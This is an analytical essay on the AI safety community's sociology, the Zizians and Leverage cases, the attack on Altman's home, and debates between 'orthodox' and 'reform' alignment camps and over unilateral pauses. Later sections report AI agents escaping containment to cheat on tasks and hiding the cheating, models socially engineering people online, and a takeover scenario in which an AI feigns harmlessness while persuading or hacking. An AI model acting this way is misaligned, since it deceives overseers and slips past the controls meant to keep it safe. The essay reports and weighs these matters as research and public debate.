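Whether or not a belief resembles a religious one, people may hold it because of good arguments or mainly because their friends and employers hold it. To tell which, one has to look at what the believers read, who pays them and whose word they take. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues did this in the study that described the AI safety community as an epistemic community.

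### How the network recruits and teaches

Ahmed discussed the research in 2024 on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The group started in 2022 by asking who worked on AI safety. They looked first at Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation with a large job board. They then studied four places where, in their view, the community produces its knowledge and its members: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

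The forums and the career advice bring people into the community. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and AI safety used to score very well on neglect because almost nobody worked on it. Ahmed thinks the field is no longer neglected, given how much money has come into it. Researchers in the community post papers to the forums without peer review, and others build on them quickly because they believe there is little time.

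That belief comes partly from forecasting. Members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, and many choose careers based on these estimates. A doctorate doesn't seem worthwhile to someone who expects the world to change beyond recognition in three years. Ahmed wondered what people with timelines of three to five years, the earliest of which end in 2027, would say once that time had passed.

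The prize competitions are the oddest of the four. In 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about AI. After FTX's collapse, Beckstead, who had left the fund, told contestants they would probably never receive the money and suggested they enter a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. That contest received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, because it wanted challenges to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking".

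Churches do not usually pay outsiders to argue against their beliefs, as a funder in the alignment movement has done. However, the funder wrote the question, and someone who thinks the whole subject is a distraction is unlikely to spend a month answering it.

The student in Ahmed and colleagues' sketch passes through several of these places, and each makes her slightly more dependent on the same people. At first only her reading changes. Ahmed names a canon that includes *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. She finds the argument convincing. If she has doubts, the people best able to discuss them are those who gave her the books.

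A newcomer to AI safety needs training. MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, saw applications rise about twentyfold in three years and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors with EA ties funds much of this training, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025). Her mentor's good opinion will matter when she looks for work, because small organisations like to hire people they know. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a research team called Dovetail, said that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than having to vet a stranger.

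Her salary may well come from the same donors. Open Philanthropy gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and its renaming as Coefficient Giving in 2025. She moves to Berkeley or London, shares a house with colleagues and eventually dates one of them. Transformer suggests it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company.

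Now suppose she comes to think extinction very unlikely. Nobody will threaten her, and she can express her doubt on LessWrong. But if she acts on it, she may have to give up her job and things will become awkward at home, so she has good reasons not to examine the question very hard.

People in other professions live like this too. Academics marry each other so often that they call the difficulty of finding two jobs in one town the "two-body problem". But a cancer researcher who abandons a theory can usually go on studying cancer, while a safety researcher who abandons the idea of catastrophe has lost the reason for the job.

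Some people join for companionship and adopt the beliefs later or not at all. In 2019, Ahmed met people who wore EA merchandise but said they were not really effective altruists and just liked the community. She found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and thought many wanted somewhere to discuss these worries without being laughed at.

This research shows that the community has the means to teach people what to think, but not how many members fear AI because someone taught them to, since people who already fear AI will seek out others who do. Having an epistemic culture is also not a fault. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term in 1999 with a book about particle physicists and molecular biologists.

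The same problem affects comparisons between workplaces. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI that could automate AI research. Everyone interviewed at the leading companies said colleagues discussed the idea regularly, and one said the leaders encouraged it. Academics had often given it little thought, and described universities as sceptical after decades of broken promises about AI. The company researchers may have picked up their colleagues' beliefs, but they may also know more because they see the strongest models first.

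### Yudkowsky's standing

Critics who call the community a cult usually see Yudkowsky as its leader. Few living scientists have had as much influence as he has over who enters their field. Many of the most prominent alignment researchers credit his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join, and he named many of the problems they work on.

Yudkowsky has much less power over what people do once they are in the community. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan, the Rationalist writer who criticised the TESCREAL label, says he has stayed out of community-building, from the first Rationalist group house, Benton House, to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong today. According to Brennan, he keeps company with people who disagree with him, discourages followers from cutting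 themselves off, and rarely asks them to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan is a sympathetic source, but the essay is not simply flattering, since it also reports that several interviewees thought Yudkowsky's early posts contained the raw material for a cult.

He has occasionally used more direct authority. In 2010 he used his position as head of the forum to ban discussion of Roko's Basilisk. The ban is hard to reconcile with a community devoted to open argument, and it also failed, because it made the Basilisk famous.

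Members often dispute Yudkowsky openly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long essay on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute. It became one of the most popular posts on the site. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, replied with a list of the points on which he agreed and disagreed. His reply also became one of the site's highest-rated posts.

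Neither man suffered for it. Karnofsky went on to help run Open Philanthropy, whose grants gave him far more influence over the field than Yudkowsky has. Christiano founded a research institute and later took a senior post at the US government's AI testing centre. People don't seem to defer to Yudkowsky in their estimates of the danger either. Hubinger thinks the danger is high enough to warn the public, yet his estimate is far below Yudkowsky's. The two estimates answer slightly different questions, but the gap is too big for that to explain.

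Members may defer to others instead. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in several of the groups discussed below, told Brennan that Rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". They learn that the usual experts are unreliable, find that they cannot work everything out alone, and look for someone who is "even more right", as Brennan puts it. Effective altruists also tend to defer to more experienced members, and they complain about this at length. Brennan thinks it mostly leads to poorly considered opinions about charities.

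Most of this evidence is testimony from people who were there. It is enough to reject the idea that everyone obeys a single prophet, but it doesn't show how many members have checked the arguments for themselves. A better test would be to ask members to reconstruct the case for catastrophe, and the best case against it, without naming anyone who believes either.

### A field outside the universities

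The people who decide which work gets funded, staffed and read also have influence. AI safety researchers built most of the institutions that make these decisions, and built them outside academia.

Universities had not wanted AI safety researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". So the religious comparison helped keep safety researchers out of universities, where sceptical colleagues would have tested their ideas.

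There were also practical reasons to stay out. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has, and companies let few outsiders study their models closely. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning also has problems, including tired reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

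In the field's own system, researchers publish without paywalls and get detailed, good-faith comments within days. They can change projects without waiting for a grant committee, and colleagues who trust each other share results early. Non-profits can also study dangers that a company's communications staff might prefer to keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee said the company had many lawyers and publicists who read research papers for anything unflattering.

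The researchers gave up independent criticism. Krueger asked safety researchers why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, and one of the three usual answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover methods published years ago.

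The funding, employment and friendship links can also create conflicts of interest. METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous new models are, has hired people from the companies whose models it tests. It grew out of an organisation founded by Christiano, who is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally handle such ties in good faith. Its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which it disclosed in the essay.

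It is harder to show that insularity has changed what researchers believe. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and friendly grant-makers for the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's money and publications, casts some doubt on his claim about grant-makers. It finds that interpretability received only about $1 million in grants but attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Company leaders may still have set the fashion, or researchers may simply have found the subject interesting.

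Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a more careful case in 2025 about research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. They compared this research with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who had spent years teaching chimpanzees to sign, and badly wanted them to talk, read sentences into what was often imitation of the trainer. They noted that most of the papers reporting rogue behaviour came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter experiments rather than less concern. Since the Hugging Face incident, researchers no longer need to strain to find bad behaviour, but they can still misread the reasons for it.

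Pressure from inside a group can also make people understate a danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" at the company than claims about the downsides.

Ahmed, a more severe critic, told Overthink that the way the field was built has parallels with race science, whose supporters founded journals to make it respectable when many researchers rejected it. But founders of new sciences nearly always start journals, including those who turn out to be right. To support the comparison, she would need to show that safety journals accept work that a fair outsider would reject.

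Ahmed also worries about the AI safety field's reach. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points out that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. Readers may wrongly conclude that most experts agree with the field, though its members may be influential enough to belong on those lists.

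The community is less isolated than it was. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or funding programmes, and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct to address the insularity that remains. The code would require researchers to publish their materials and report the results of deliberate attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check claims that members now accept on reputation.

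### Leverage Research and the Zizians

In a 2007 post called "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly work against it, because people naturally favour their own side and overrate their leaders. He compared this effort to air conditioning, which keeps a house cool only while it is running. Calling the cause "rationality", he wrote, gives no protection.

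People disagree about what makes a group a cult. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggests that cults have perhaps five to ten typical traits, such as unusual beliefs held strongly and a charismatic leader, and that people start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. By that standard, the Rationalists would fairly easily count as "cult-y", as would some start-ups. Brennan avoids the argument by writing about "dysfunctional" groups, and knows of perhaps half a dozen in or near the community. Some did a great deal of harm, while others did none "but bad takes".

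Leverage Research was an independent organisation in the Bay Area that set out to find a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers called the first version Connection Theory. They charted how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and they practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolves to tell the truth and then says what they believe. A researcher who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship when the two had only had a bad week.

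When the theory proved incomplete, people at Leverage tried bodywork and other alternative practices. Some came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Colleagues had to work around each other's beliefs in magic to decide who would buy the groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

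Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be kept awake by panic attacks from her own sessions. Researchers lived together, dated each other and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and post. The research groups kept secrets from one another, though some stayed quite normal, including one that developed a cryptocurrency.

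The "Zizians" are a small, loose group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists named after a blogger called Ziz. They had quarrelled with the community's mainstream long before anyone died. In 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others at a protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches Rationalist techniques.

Six people have died violently in events connected with the group. In 2022, members in California attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword. He survived and shot one of them dead. Someone later shot dead another member's parents at their Pennsylvania home, and in January 2025 a gun battle in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian, according to The Ruffian, a commentator's newsletter. Lind, the main witness against several members, was killed the same month. The man accused of killing him had apparently never met Ziz and had only read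 the blog.

### Brennan's explanation

Brennan interviewed ten people connected with these and similar groups. Brennan is a Rationalist, and the community is so small that the interviewees included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties helped Brennan interview people who would not have talked to a reporter, but also mean that Brennan likes many of the people in the story.

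Scholars who study abusive groups often treat doctrine as incidental and blame sleep deprivation, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of the interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs did the damage. Brennan agrees about the Zizians, who believed they should always escalate when threatened, based on an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). Such theories start from a sensible idea, that people have less reason to threaten you if they know you will never give in, but acting on it when facing an armed police officer is very dangerous. Brennan admits that the account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

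Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, as many people with strange beliefs never do. They also admire "agency", the willingness to break with custom in pursuit of a goal. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early and correct alarm about Covid. But the habits are dangerous for someone whose theory is wrong, and more so for someone who adopted the theory from a person who only seemed to have thought about it a lot.

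The people most drawn to such groups were often in trouble already. In his early posts, Yudkowsky seems to promise that learning to think better can make anyone brilliant and effective, and help them shape humanity's future. That appeals most to people who are ill, lonely, out of work or estranged from their families. They arrive in the Bay Area and find ordinary people who have, in Brennan's words, "no brain tricks you can't get from Statistics 101" or a good therapy workbook. Some of them keep looking for the abilities he seemed to promise.

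Brennan thinks fear of extinction makes this worse. If AI is about to kill everyone, hardly anything else seems worth doing, but most people lack the skills to get a job in AI safety. A person who believes depression is stopping them from saving the world will try almost anything to cure it. One interviewee said the Zizians had a story in which "they matter" and doing strange things was justified. The same person thought huge stakes make it hard to keep things in proportion, so a traffic stop and an argument about the washing-up can feel equally momentous.

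Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity, though his beliefs and vulnerability were much like those of people whom other groups harmed. Brennan thinks the difference was how people spent their days. At Benton House they learned to drive, wrote blog posts and looked for jobs. In the harmful groups they talked for ten hours at a time about psychology and one another's motives, with no outside test of whether they were right.

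This explanation fits Leverage well, since its cryptocurrency team had a product to build and stayed sane. But Brennan chose the cases knowing how each had turned out. A group that is falling apart will spend more time discussing itself, so the long conversations may have been partly a symptom of the groups' troubles.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Andreessen's "apocalypse cult" remark was an accusation about a particular crime. He made it soon after the news broke, when he had very little information, and more has come out since. Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they also say that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside.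 He had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Moreno-Gama's motive to the same "doomer" canon that influenced Altman. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Both could be true, since psychotic people often build delusions from ideas they have encountered.

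PauseAI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, joined other safety advocates in condemning the attack, saying it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". The approval that Transformer noticed came mostly from members of the public who dislike AI and have no connection with the safety community. If Andreessen were right about a cult with obedient followers, one would expect the approval to come mostly from within that community.

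Someone who warns of a catastrophe may share responsibility for violence they did not want. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was writing about states and treaties, but a disturbed reader who believes that everyone is about to die may ignore the difference between state force and private violence. If this makes the warning illegitimate, though, then campaigns against abortion, animal testing and climate change are illegitimate too, because all of them have attracted some violent people. Blaming the movement as Andreessen did would require evidence that someone in it encouraged the attack, approved of it or helped.

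Transformer makes the more modest criticism that a small technical community spread alarm before building a political movement in which frightened people could do something useful. On this view, more campaigning about AI might make violence less likely.

In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a possible accomplice. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is only slight evidence of a conspiracy, and it is not evidence about the safety community.

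Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faces federal and local charges. He has a diagnosis that would allow his lawyers to ask for treatment instead of prosecution, but in July they said they were not seeking this for now. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

### What a few cases can show

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but a killing motivated by a decision theory gets more press coverage than a killing over money.

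We can learn little from the raw number of deaths, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the Rationalist community had 10,000 members for fifteen years, or 150,000 person-years. At about five homicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the recent American average, we would expect seven or eight killings. The Zizian cases produced six deaths, including those of two Zizians.

This comparison makes the Rationalists look better than it should, because most of them are well-educated people with professional jobs, among whom murder is much rarer than average. But the six deaths are all connected with one small group, so statistically they are closer to a single event than to six independent signs of a violent culture. Nobody can estimate a rate from one event with any confidence.

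The number of abusive groups would be more informative. To judge whether half a dozen is a lot, someone would have to count such groups in communities of similar size whose members are similarly young, idealistic and short of money. Brennan mentions two possible comparisons from the same region, the Esalen retreat centre and Circling, a practice of intense group conversation. Animal-rights activism and start-ups are other possibilities. The researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as abuse and search equally hard in each community, because abuse is more likely to be written about in a community with many bloggers.

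Even if a count found many abusive groups, fear of AI might not be the cause. Of the groups Brennan describes, Leverage studied psychology, and a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus took its ideas from a role-playing game about magic. Many safety researchers are not Rationalists. If abusive groups were common among Rationalists who don't worry about AI, and rare among worried researchers who aren't Rationalists, the promise to remake a person's mind would be the likelier cause.

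## What do the orthodox and reform camps disagree about?

Few people in the AI safety community have ever joined a group like Leverage, but far more have spent years arguing about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. In November 2022, about halfway through a year at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson divided these people into two camps in his blog post *Reform AI Alignment*.

He was responding to people who call AI alignment a religion. His more serious answer was that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He also joked that if alignment is a religion, it is big enough to have a Reform branch, like Judaism, alongside an Orthodox branch typified by Yudkowsky and MIRI. He counted himself as Reform, along with a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

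Aaronson listed eight differences between the camps:

| Subject | Orthodox view | Reform view |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the outcome | A few elite engineers will save or destroy humanity within a decade or two. Other troubles matter only if they affect those engineers. | Wars, climate change and the state of democracy matter too, partly because they affect who builds AI and whether the builders cooperate. |
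| The public | Most people can't understand the problem, and experts will have to save them despite themselves. | Winning broad public support for a policy is close to a moral duty. |
| The main danger | A misaligned AI deceives people while it works to destroy them. | People who use AI as a weapon are at least as worrying, and will become dangerous much sooner. |
| Research on existing systems | Today's systems pose trivial dangers, so studying them is of limited use. | Studying them is one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas are promising. |
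| Speed | An AI might go from seeming harmless to plotting to kill everyone in hours or days. | Informed people will see the disaster coming decades ahead, as with climate change, but fail to organise against it. |
| The "pivotal act" | Someone may need to take one drastic step, such as using an aligned AI for worldwide surveillance, so that nobody can build a misaligned one. | Such a step could bring about the very disaster it is supposed to prevent. |
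| Mainstream science | Its norms are too slow for the emergency. | The field needs mainstream scientists on its side. |
| Pure intelligence | A superintelligence could think its way to physical power, for example by tricking a laboratory into making nanobots. | It would also need electricity, good connections to the physical world and probably human allies. |

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also worked at OpenAI at the time, answered all eight points in a comment under the post. He called Aaronson's account of the engineers, the public, the main danger and existing systems "a bit lopsided/biased but basically right", and defended the orthodox view of each.

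He wrote that other catastrophes are large risks but small compared with misaligned AI. He thought the outcome would depend on whether roughly a thousand engineers did a good job on safety, and that it didn't matter whether anyone called them elite. He argued that most people support vaccines without understanding them because they trust experts, so the important thing was to convince the experts. He also thought people would be furious if they knew what was happening in the AI industry, but would find out too late to do much about it.

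Kokotajlo expected AI to give people the means to destroy the world only about a year before AI could do so on its own. He put the chance of someone using those means in that year at around 5%, and thought the risk from misaligned AI was much higher. He also asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could teach anyone to align a system that might be deceiving them. The orthodox camp was pessimistic largely because researchers would lack feedback on such systems, and people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback.

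Kokotajlo rejected the other four descriptions as unfair. Even Yudkowsky had often talked about a takeover developing over about six months, and Kokotajlo had been saying a few months to a few years. Orthodox researchers also worried that a pivotal act could backfire, but they thought that without one, somebody would eventually build a misaligned AI. In the usual example, which was milder than worldwide surveillance, a narrow AI would help upload alignment researchers, who could then think faster and find a better solution. Kokotajlo still wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it encouraged people to build more powerful AI on the grounds that they would use it for good.

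He said the orthodox camp would love mainstream scientists to join, but doubted they would do so quickly enough. He couldn't tell what Aaronson meant by repudiating the norms of science. If it meant accepting lower standards of evidence, he said, the description was false. If it meant sending results straight to AI companies without waiting for journal publication, he thought the two camps merely disagreed about strategy.

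No one thought a superintelligence could do without electricity. Kokotajlo thought it could get what it needed fairly easily, by pretending to be harmless while it persuaded people or hacked into computer systems. He suspected the real disagreement was about how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies.

### The trouble with the labels

Aaronson's joke partly helps the critics who compare AI alignment to a religion. One commenter, Hyman Rosen, liked the analogy because "just like Judaism, both sides are wrong". He said that gods do not exist and neither does the risk that these researchers study. Aaronson chose the names and put himself in the reform camp. The names also favour that camp, because to a secular reader "orthodox" suggests someone who believes what tradition requires, while "reform" suggests someone who has learned from the modern world.

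Another commenter objected that the eight points divide people within the real groups instead of separating one group from another. Many people who do not think humanity is doomed, for example, are still wary of public campaigning. A third commenter scored himself as reform on five points, orthodox on two and neither on one. Labels like these can also do harm by making people feel they should agree with everything on their side's list.

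### The eight differences in 2026

Both camps wanted mainstream scientists to take the risk seriously, and many now do. In October 2026, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read among Rationalists, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% thought safety research should have higher priority. A researcher can hold these views and still reject the rest of the orthodox picture.

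The camps now have less reason to argue about research on existing systems, mostly because the systems have changed. Kokotajlo's question about DALL-E was a good one in 2022, since an image generator has no plans to hide. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He treats these incidents as cases of misalignment in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Researchers can therefore study misaligned, deceptive agents using existing systems. It is still an open question whether a remedy that works on these systems would work on a superintelligence.

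The argument over misaligned versus misused AI has also become less sharp. Bengio, a mainstream academic, devoted much of his speech to agents that acted against instructions. Kokotajlo's organisation now predicts that the race between AI companies will end in either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power", and humans could cause the second.

Kokotajlo has also moved a long way from a story about a thousand engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario he helped to write, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries deter one another from cheating by threatening each other's computing hardware, much as nuclear powers threaten each other's cities. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence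 would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively, which illustrates Aaronson's argument that politics and AI are tied together.

On public outreach, the orthodox camp changed its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for general readers, and in November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. MIRI's chief executive said the campaign would let people "see what they’re being signed up for" and refuse. A LessWrong user criticised the video in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) for not defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone, and said viewers would learn only that extinction is bad, which they already knew.

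Some people in the community still don't want the public involved. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says they seem to see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". She thinks the danger of involving the public is small.

Support for a pivotal act may also have moved from the orthodox camp to the reform camp. MIRI, which Aaronson put at the head of the camp that talked about pivotal acts, now wants everyone to stop building more capable AI. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead over competitors for alignment research, and finally let AI improve itself very quickly and gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 infers this from Anthropic's conduct, and Anthropic's staff might well describe their aims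 differently. If CA23 is right, Kokotajlo's 2022 worry about the term "pivotal act" was justified.

People still disagree about speed, but over a narrower range than hours to decades. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter, said in *AI #195* that AI systems able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Aaronson was right that informed people would see a danger coming and fail to organise against it. Bengio told the Security Council that company heads admit their products pose catastrophic risks and say they are locked in a race. But the warning may prove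 much shorter than the decades Aaronson expected.

The camps still disagree about what pure intelligence can do. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) quotes Aaronson's reaction to the recent run of proofs, which was "HOLY SHIT", four times. But a proof doesn't require a factory or an accomplice, so it is little evidence about whether an AI could acquire either.

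The incidents with agents are more relevant. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, mentions in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the company's models have used social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access) on people online. This somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view that an AI could get human help, though fooling a stranger is much easier than recruiting allies for a takeover.

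### Should people who fear AI stop building it?

The fiercest argument of autumn 2026 was over whether people who fear a catastrophe should work at the companies that might cause it, a question Aaronson's list leaves out. Benton had decided to join the testing organisation METR because he thought competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety. Coxon resigned within two weeks of that decision.

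On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted he had dismissed warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to release.

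Bengio rejected the argument that America must build such AI before China does, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. In his view, no company and neither country is ready to build it safely. He wanted people who left to work on safety elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was open about recruiting for LawZero as well as giving advice.

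Alexander opposed this kind of advice in a LessWrong post called "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He defined SURA by three demands, as quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Each applies to people who are "alignment-pilled", slang for being convinced that alignment is a serious problem:

- Companies must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing without them.
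- Employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

Alexander describes two plans, taking one of the names from *AI 2040*. Plan A is a global pause. Plan C, as he uses the term, is everything people might do without a pause. He thinks Plan A is best and that people should work for it, but that it will probably fail. A large part of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C going well. Under Plan C, it helps if the leading companies care about alignment. If those companies shut down and their careful employees leave, someone less careful will take the lead. Alexander thinks SURA might also make a global pause less likely.

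Decker agrees. He argues that safety measures take time and money, so a company needs a lead over its rivals to adopt them. If the leaders paused, he says, the others would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his opinions are his own.

The odds matter a great deal here. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving. Without a pause, suppose the chance of survival is 50% if careful companies stay in the race and 30% if they drop out. If they stay in, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54%. If they drop out, the chance of a pause has to rise from 10% to 40% to give the same overall chance of survival.

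A pessimist might put the chance of surviving without a pause at only 5% with careful companies in the race and 3% without them. Dropping out would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a pause from 10% to just over 12%. So two people with the same values could give a friend at Anthropic opposite advice if one of them thinks alignment is much harder.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may not happen and that people should care about their chances without one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doesn't think one plan always gains at the other's expense. He isn't sure, but he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears, since both support campaigning for a global pause.

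In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving instead describes one leading company that stops training more powerful models, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if no one else follows. Alexander would prefer companies to agree to pause together. Irving replies that this isn't necessarily easier, because a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit itself, while a joint pause would require each company to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, which companies seldom do.

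Vitalik Buterin, an admirer of Alexander, made the strongest moral objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his description, the companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

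Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that anyone convinced they are on the right side can reason this way, including American nationalists who want to dominate the world with AI. Alexander himself used to urge people to prefer "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas a head start in a race helps whoever has it.

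Alexander replied by analogy that one can hate war without asking Ukraine to surrender, and want nuclear disarmament without asking one country to disarm alone. Ben Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, disagrees with it, and offers other analogies. In one, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one, and says that its own staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

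Ukraine's weapons mainly endanger its enemy, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its makers as much as anyone else. Alexander's comparison therefore works only if a careful company's AI would be much safer than a careless one's. That depends on how hard alignment is and how long a lead the careful company has.

### Are these doctrinal disputes?

Several participants have changed their positions, including MIRI on public outreach, which one would not expect if these disputes were doctrinal. *AI 2027* invited criticism, as the Future Fund had, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In November 2025 it added a dated note explaining what it had meant by 2027. Churches change their teaching too, but Irving's pause also comes with a test, since the company resumes training if nobody follows.

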